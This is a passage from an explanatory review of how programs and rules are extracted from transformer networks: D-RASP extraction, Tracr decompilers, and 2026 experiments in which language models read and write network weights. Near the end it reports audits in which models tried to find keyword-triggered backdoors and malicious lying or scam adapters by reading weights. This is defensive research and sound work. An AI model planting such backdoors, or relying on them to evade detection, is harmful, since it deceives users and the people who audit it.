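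Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random weights. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program. The networks did the same computation in different heads, and a D-RASP program doesn't specify where in the network a computation takes place.

### Copying a list and checking brackets

Another network learned to copy lists in which no symbol occurs twice. For the list 7, 3, 9, it reads a start marker, the list and a separator, and then has to produce 7, 3, 9 and an end marker. The extracted program first stores, at every position, the symbol from the position before:

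| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 |
| Stored previous symbol | none | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |

The program then looks for a position whose stored symbol equals the current symbol. At position 6 the current symbol is 7. Position 3 has a stored 7, so it outputs the symbol at position 3, which is 3. Special entries for the markers produce the first symbol after the separator, and a constant in favour of the end marker stops the copying.

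The same two steps make up an "induction head", a mechanism that other researchers had already described in real language models. The extraction found it automatically and expressed every operation with named matrices alone. The program was correct on every test input but agreed with the network on only 94% of them. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the network was at least 99% accurate at every length.

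The bracket program handles strings of opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b) nested at most four deep. After each symbol, the network has to indicate every symbol that could come next. The program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line again computes shares, although the rule depends on the numbers of brackets. The start marker lets the program convert shares to counts, because it occurs exactly once and its share is therefore that of a single symbol. After aab, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for a and 1/4 for b. The difference between a and b is 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The second line allows another a if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, allows b if a is ahead, and allows the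 string to end if a and b are equal.

No named function matched this second line, which remains a small neural network inside the program. The rule about differences is Huang and colleagues' interpretation of its outputs on sample inputs. In their published programs, named versions replace only 34% of select operations, 30% of projections and 19% of feed-forward operations.

Extraction can also reveal changes that don't show up in test scores. One network learned to copy lists in which symbols may repeat but no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice. At step 3,300 of training, it matched the last two symbols with two separate selects. By the end of training, its accuracy had hardly changed, but it used a more complicated mechanism, in which a feed-forward layer combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable with an entry for every possible triple.

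### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they tried many sizes and settings and kept the network that generalised best. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 symbols entirely right.

Extraction succeeds if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The program matches on an input only if it agrees with the network at every position that counted in training. When copying a list, it must agree on every symbol of the copy and on the end marker. For a formal language, it must give the same full set of allowed next symbols as the network at every position.

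| Tasks | Best network generalises? | Number of tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks without a program are binary addition, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and copying strings with unlimited repetition. The formal languages without one include the third, fifth and sixth Tomita grammars, on which the networks did not generalise. They came close on the third, scoring 88.3% on the longest inputs.

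Some of the successful programs are tiny because the languages are simple. The program for the first Tomita grammar, strings of 1s, is a constant. The program for the second, repetitions of 10, is a single table that maps the current symbol to the symbols allowed next.

### Does failure mean that there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues treat the failures as evidence about the networks. They think a network that does not generalise probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They accept that the method could also miss a program that exists, for instance if normalisation cannot be made linear, but think this is uncommon.

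One result supports them. When they kept the original normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%, so making normalisation linear was not the only obstacle for those networks.

However, extraction can also fail when a short program exists. For the bracket languages, it worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, although the depth-3 network had perfect scores at every length. Changing one threshold in the depth-4 program gives a short program for depth 3. The network may compute its answers differently, but it uses normalisation in a way that D-RASP cannot express, which doesn't make its method complicated. Extraction also failed for the fourth Tomita grammar, which forbids three 0s in a row, although the network generalised perfectly and a program only has to look at the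 last two symbols.

A third failure fits the theory better. It involves the language of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, which no C-RASP program can recognise. The network still scored 100% up to length 150, but Huang and colleagues suspect their test strings were too easy. Success at length 150 also does not guarantee success at length 1,000. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP account the most predictive one known, but notes that, in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be for a C-RASP task.

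Repeated training runs show that generalisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for extracting a program from a network. All ten networks trained to copy lists with unique pairs generalised, but only seven yielded programs. Another ten were trained to find the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings. None reached 90% on the longest inputs, but two yielded programs.

The choice of test inputs also explains part of the failure. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match them only up to length 50. Extraction then found a short program for three of them, which had failed the main test because they behaved erratically on long inputs. For the other three, making normalisation linear still reduced the match to almost nothing.

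A better test of the paper's interpretation would use networks known to contain a short program, such as those produced by the Tracr compiler. If extraction often failed on them, its failure on another network would be weak evidence that the network lacks a short program. Success would be less informative, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. For the depth-3 network, one could add a normalising operation to D-RASP and see whether a short program appears. One could also remove normalisation gradually, as Baroni and colleagues did, but the extra training might itself introduce the algorithm that extraction then finds. No experiment of this kind can prove that a network has no short program, because the search may have missed it.

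### What a 90% match leaves open

The 90% threshold is much stricter for tasks with longer answers. An answer matches only if every symbol does, so if errors were independent, matching 90% of 100-symbol answers would require about 99.9% agreement per symbol. The most-frequent-letter task has a single output symbol, so 90% agreement on that symbol is enough.

The mismatches can also be concentrated in one kind of input, so pruning can delete a mechanism that handles a rare pattern while barely lowering the average match rate.

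Replacing a program's learned operations with named ones makes it more readable but can reduce its fidelity. Average fidelity stayed at 95%, but two programs that had met the threshold fell below it. Fidelity dropped from 92% to 80% for one version of the interleaved task and from 94% to 86% for one counting program.

A sufficient program may not capture everything the network does. For example, a deleted head might be a backup that does the same job as one that remains. The final program is also partly a fitted approximation, because Huang and colleagues train small replacement networks to reproduce the original outputs when they split a feed-forward layer into operations with one input each.

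### Rules for parts of real language models

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data contain so much grammar, world knowledge and other varied material. They consider it plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a hint, but they have not tested this. Their method would also need changes for most current models, which encode positions differently from GPT-2. By their line-counting formula, even the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would start from about 10^26 lines, so the method could work only if the early stages of pruning removed nearly all of them.

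Other researchers have extracted rules for small parts of language models. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, worked with the smallest GPT-2. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, on the output of each attention head. They then looked for rules that predict when a feature is active:

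- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" somewhere after "If".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature becomes more active when the word "games" appears several times.

The method derives the rules from the weights. For each output feature, it calculates how strongly every earlier feature promotes it and which current features attend to that earlier one. There are about 600 million possible pairs of earlier and current features, so the method keeps the 100 most promising earlier features, pairs each with 100 current ones, and ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs.

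About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. Absence rules were common even in the first layer. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a suppressing partner as over a fourth in its abstract and over a third in its introduction. Adding the suppressing word to real examples weakened the features, so the evidence for these rules includes an intervention as well as a correlation.

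These results probably overstate the rules' precision. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on the inputs that activated each feature most strongly, mixed with an equal number of random inputs that did not activate it. They acknowledge that such a sample rarely includes near misses, which resemble the positive examples but do not activate the feature. The rules also cover only single attention heads. In higher layers, their conditions refer to other features that need their own descriptions, and the feed-forward layers remain unexplained.

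Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention patterns with Python programs instead. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examples of where a head attends, and it wrote a program to predict the head's attention from the text alone. The process cost about $150 for 1,664 heads in four models.

To measure the overlap between predicted and real attention, they took the smaller and the larger of the two values for every pair of positions, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first word and 0.2 on the previous one, and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. With the best program for each head, the overlap averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. The best program for a head was usually one written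 for a different head.

Replacing a quarter of the heads' attention patterns with programs, starting with the best fits, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. But many of those heads attend mainly to the first word and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting such heads did no more damage than replacing their attention patterns until about a quarter of all heads were gone, so success on these heads is weak evidence that the programs capture anything important. The programs also replace only the choice of where to attend, while the network still computes what information to move and what to do with it.

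In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared a language model's final predictions with those of simpler rules, built from the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. The rules' top prediction for the next word matched the transformer's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Like TREPAN's trees, these rules describe only the model's predictions, not how it computes them.

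## Language models that translate weights into code

Researchers designed the steps for extraction into D-RASP by hand. Another approach is to give the weights to a second neural network and have it write the program. Atkinson (2024) argues in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a model might learn to go straight from weights to an interpretation, because a network's weights and architecture completely determine its behaviour. Training such a model requires a large set of networks paired with their programs, but very few trained networks come with one.

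### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, turns RASP programs into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own dimensions of the residual stream. Researchers can therefore generate random programs, compile them, and use the resulting pairs of weights and code to train a decompiler to recover the code from the weights.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. They modelled their decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. It takes in weight matrices, each labelled with its place and role, and produces lines of code, each made of a function and up to three inputs.

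The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly. For another 47%, its code differed from the original but computed the same outputs, so 73% of its programs were correct in function. In one such pair, one program took the absolute value of a count, while the other replaced negative values with 0. Their outputs matched because a count is never negative.

Equivalent programs were common in this dataset, which makes the 73% somewhat less impressive. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. Thurnherr and Riesen say that a person may need several minutes to work out what even one of these short programs does.

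Fixed rules could undo Tracr's work without any learning, but they would fail on every other network. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis, hoped that a learned decompiler would carry over to networks that look more like trained ones, and tested three kinds:

- Compiled networks come straight from Tracr.
- Compressed networks keep the compiled layers, but a learned matrix squeezes the vector that passes between them into fewer numbers, so the variables overlap.
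- Imitating networks start from random weights, and training makes the output of each layer match that of a compiled network.

| Networks | Number of networks | Code elements correct | Programs at least 70% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 60% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Imitating | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0% |

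Baker recovered far fewer complete programs than Thurnherr and Riesen, even from compiled networks. Some of Baker's programs were longer, with up to 15 lines, and the decompiler predicted all the lines at once instead of basing each line on the ones before it. If it missed one line, every later line was in the wrong place and counted as an error. It did worst on position-by-position operations, because Tracr can merge several of them into one layer.

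Accuracy fell as the weights became less tidy, but the training sets also became smaller, so Baker could not separate the two causes. Even the imitating networks were easier to translate into code than ordinary trained ones, because they copied a known program layer by layer. Atkinson recounts that Lauro Langosco, who supervised the thesis, and colleagues also trained a model to generate RASP code from compiled networks.

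### Networks written by a language model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2, 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model can read and write neural network weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks. It correctly named the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the shape that each of three others drew.

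Astra also wrote networks for MinAtar, a set of miniature versions of Atari games. For each game, it received a description and the source code, and had to return all the weights in a single reply. Its Breakout network, which has 20,486 weights, scored 517 points. A network of the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Astra's networks scored less than the trained ones on two other games, with 53 against 55 on Asterix and 53 against 89 on Seaquest.

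The next day, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain started a replication. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) obtained three new Breakout networks from Astra, with scores of 514, 550 and 307. They suspect the PPO score of 25 is a weak baseline, since another group reported about 679 with a tuned version of PPO, though that group may have scored the game differently.

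Astra might have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To check this, Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks to play two versions of the game they had invented, one mirrored and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 points on both. The network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either, so Astra must have worked from the game code it was given.

Astra's network is essentially a compiled program. Only 815 of its weights are not zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Towell and Shavlik's KBANN also turned rules into weights, but its small weights left units noticeably short of fully on or off. Astra's much larger weights leave its units almost nothing in between:

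| Network | Weights that are not zero | Median size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

Results from older models support the same conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. It could not yet express in weights the good strategy it had written in code. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as much as its own programs.

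### Reading the Breakout network back

If Astra's network is a compiled program, it should be possible to decompile it. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to do this. Each received the weights, the architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the network's inputs and outputs. They could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network, or any layer of it, on an input or to simulate the game. These restrictions are stricter than those of most weight-based extraction methods, which also record what the network does on examples.

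Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Across 1,000 games, the network and both programs averaged 502.9 points. By contrast, the state machine that Koul and colleagues extracted from a network trained to play the full Atari Breakout scored much lower than that network.

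The two models also described the same strategy, which matches the design Astra gave when it wrote the network. Two units track which way the ball is moving. Four others compute the column where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle to that column. No part of the network responds to the bricks.

Since both models had the game's source code, they could in principle have written a sensible Breakout player and barely looked at the weights. Two further tests make this unlikely:

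- The models decompiled Breakout networks by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs again matched the networks in every state tested, including their mistakes. A sensible player would have disagreed with the two bad networks most of the time.
- The models decompiled Astra's network again without knowing anything about the game. Their programs still reproduced its outputs in every board situation, and both models worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid.

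GPT-5.6 Sol also decompiled Astra's network perfectly, although it could not write a strong one itself. For sparse networks like these, translating weights into code seems no harder than the reverse.

For Astra's network, the agreement holds even for impossible positions, because its decision units are always fully on or fully off. The corresponding units in the Opus 5.5 network have weights of 3 and −3, which can leave them partly on, so exact rules for that network hold only for positions that can occur in play.

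### The map in the first layer

The four game networks that Astra identified were trained with PPO, so nobody had put a program into them. Each takes a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, labelled by roles such as agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. The grid gives 500 inputs, each connected to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python turn this layer into a set of pictures. For each cell and channel, the code combines the 32 outgoing weights into a single size:

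size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²).

Colouring each cell by the size of its value gives one heatmap per channel. In the agent channel, Breakout shows a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Pong shows a column, Pac-Man shows the corridors of a maze, and Freeway shows a vertical band where the chicken crosses the road. Many people could guess the games from these heatmaps, though one reader told Goedecke that the games were not so obvious.

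The pictures are a by-product of training, which changes each first-layer weight in proportion to its input. A cell that is always empty therefore keeps its small starting weights, and the heatmap roughly shows where each kind of object appeared.

As a control, Takehi and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, which moves the numbers without changing them. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts with the real weights, but did no better than chance with the shuffled ones. The models must have used the arrangement of the weights, since knowledge of popular games or of the general size of the numbers would have helped equally in both conditions.

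However, shuffling destroys the heatmap along with everything else in the network, so the control can't show whether a model worked out how the network chooses its moves or only located the objects.

Tests with shuffled weights exposed guessing by weaker models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but also in 4 of 14 with shuffled weights, and it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported success with a much smaller model. Goworek and colleagues found that this model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights, so it picked up some information but was unreliable.

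### Three new games

To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiment. They used the same grid, channels and training method, trained each network for a billion steps, and asked Astra about each game three times, again without tools.

In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game every time. But it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it mistook the hitting action for one the player avoids. Astra was clearly using the weights, because when it was given a network with much less training that had used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt.

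In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. Astra correctly described a player that moves down past moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row. It also reported that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing, because the asteroid can't rise. It never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

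The third game is a shooter in which the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one attempt, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because they have strong weights although the player never leaves its row. It concluded, with 64% confidence, that they fire at targets above and below. In the other two attempts, it described the targets as things to catch. It never found that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player from behind.

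Astra therefore recovered the layout in every attempt but most of the rules of action in almost none. This contrasts with the perfect decompilation of the written Breakout network, but the two experiments differ in more than the origin of the weights. The models had Python for the written network and, in the main test, the game's source code. Astra had neither for the trained networks, and it was asked to describe the game rather than write a program. A fair comparison would give the same models a PPO-trained Breakout network, with the same tools and information, and count how often their programs chose the same move as the network. Goworek and colleagues do not report such a test.

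### Objections to the MIT results

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", but Goedecke argues that a good machine learning researcher could do everything in their post. Calculating the sizes of thousands of weights without a computer is impressive arithmetic, but anyone can read the same information from the heatmap.

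Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Astra post combines results from very different methods. Only three of the eight experiments involved reading raw weights without tools, and those networks had at most 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python. In the most publicised result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. For this repair, Astra could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The repair stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly but did not teach it any mathematics.

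In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points out that a model's ability to turn its own strategy into weights is not evidence that it understands weights produced by training. The evidence that models can read trained networks without tools consisted of four games and three shapes. The shapes were drawn by diffusion networks, whose last-layer weights are already close to pictures. Maier also missed an obvious comparison with the same strategies written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made it and found that every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Maier praises Takehi and colleagues for publishing complete logs, including every prompt and reply, so that others can check the results.

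Goworek and colleagues list the replication's own weaknesses. It was a three-day sprint, and most results come from one to five attempts. Opus 5.5 and Astra, the models under study, wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody has independently reviewed it. In the decompilation test, the instructions banned running the network, but nothing enforced the ban. Another AI agent later checked the records and found no violation.

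Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on recognising handwritten digits, a task for which nobody can write down a good program. Without seeing any images, Astra wrote networks that classified 50% of the test images correctly on average. Training the same architecture gives 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%. Astra's method thus works well on tasks where a few rules are enough, which ordinary code can already handle.

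### A planted program or a learned one

A compiled or written network is certain to contain a short program because its maker started from one, and the decompiled version can be checked against the original design. A trained network may not contain a short program, and it has no original design to check against, so a decompiler's success on planted programs does not predict its success on learned ones. Baker's imitating networks fall between the two because they have a planted program but learned weights, and Baker recovered none of their programs completely.

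The MIT experiments include two better examples of reading what training produced. In the first, Astra used Python to look for the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models that predict text letter by letter. According to Maier, its answers matched the heads that measurements had identified in all three models, with no false positives. Astra applied a method that human researchers had already published, and it produced a list of heads rather than a program for the whole model.

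The second example was a trained controller that had to back a car up before jumping a ramp and had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra received the raw weights and a recording of one failure. It changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Astra chose this change without running the network, so it must have identified something about what the weights did, though this was only one edit on one task.

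Astra's limits were clearer on harder tests. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, teaching one model in each pair to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared in its input. Astra had to identify the tampered model by reading the weights as text, without running any code. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when the tampering took place throughout training. When the tampering took place only at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time.

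Astra never found the keyword or the behaviour in either case. In the 10 successful attempts, it detected that something was wrong with the model because some rare symbols had trained weights in one model but only their starting weights in the other. It mistook these symbols, which were probably traces of the gibberish, for the trigger.

Astra also compared pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. One adapter in each pair was malicious and made the model lie or run a scam. Astra identified it in 23 of 32 attempts. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the attempts involved just two malicious adapters. When the malicious adapter acted only in response to a keyword, Astra did no better than chance.

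More attempts followed within weeks. Goworek and colleagues cite two posts by Fatih Bulut, from November 5 and 10, in which agents carried out similar audits, either on much smaller networks or with the help of Python. At the end of November, Lex Toumbourou tested how well language models read, write and edit weights, and found that Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*). The replication's results for Opus 5.5 may therefore understate what the best models can do.
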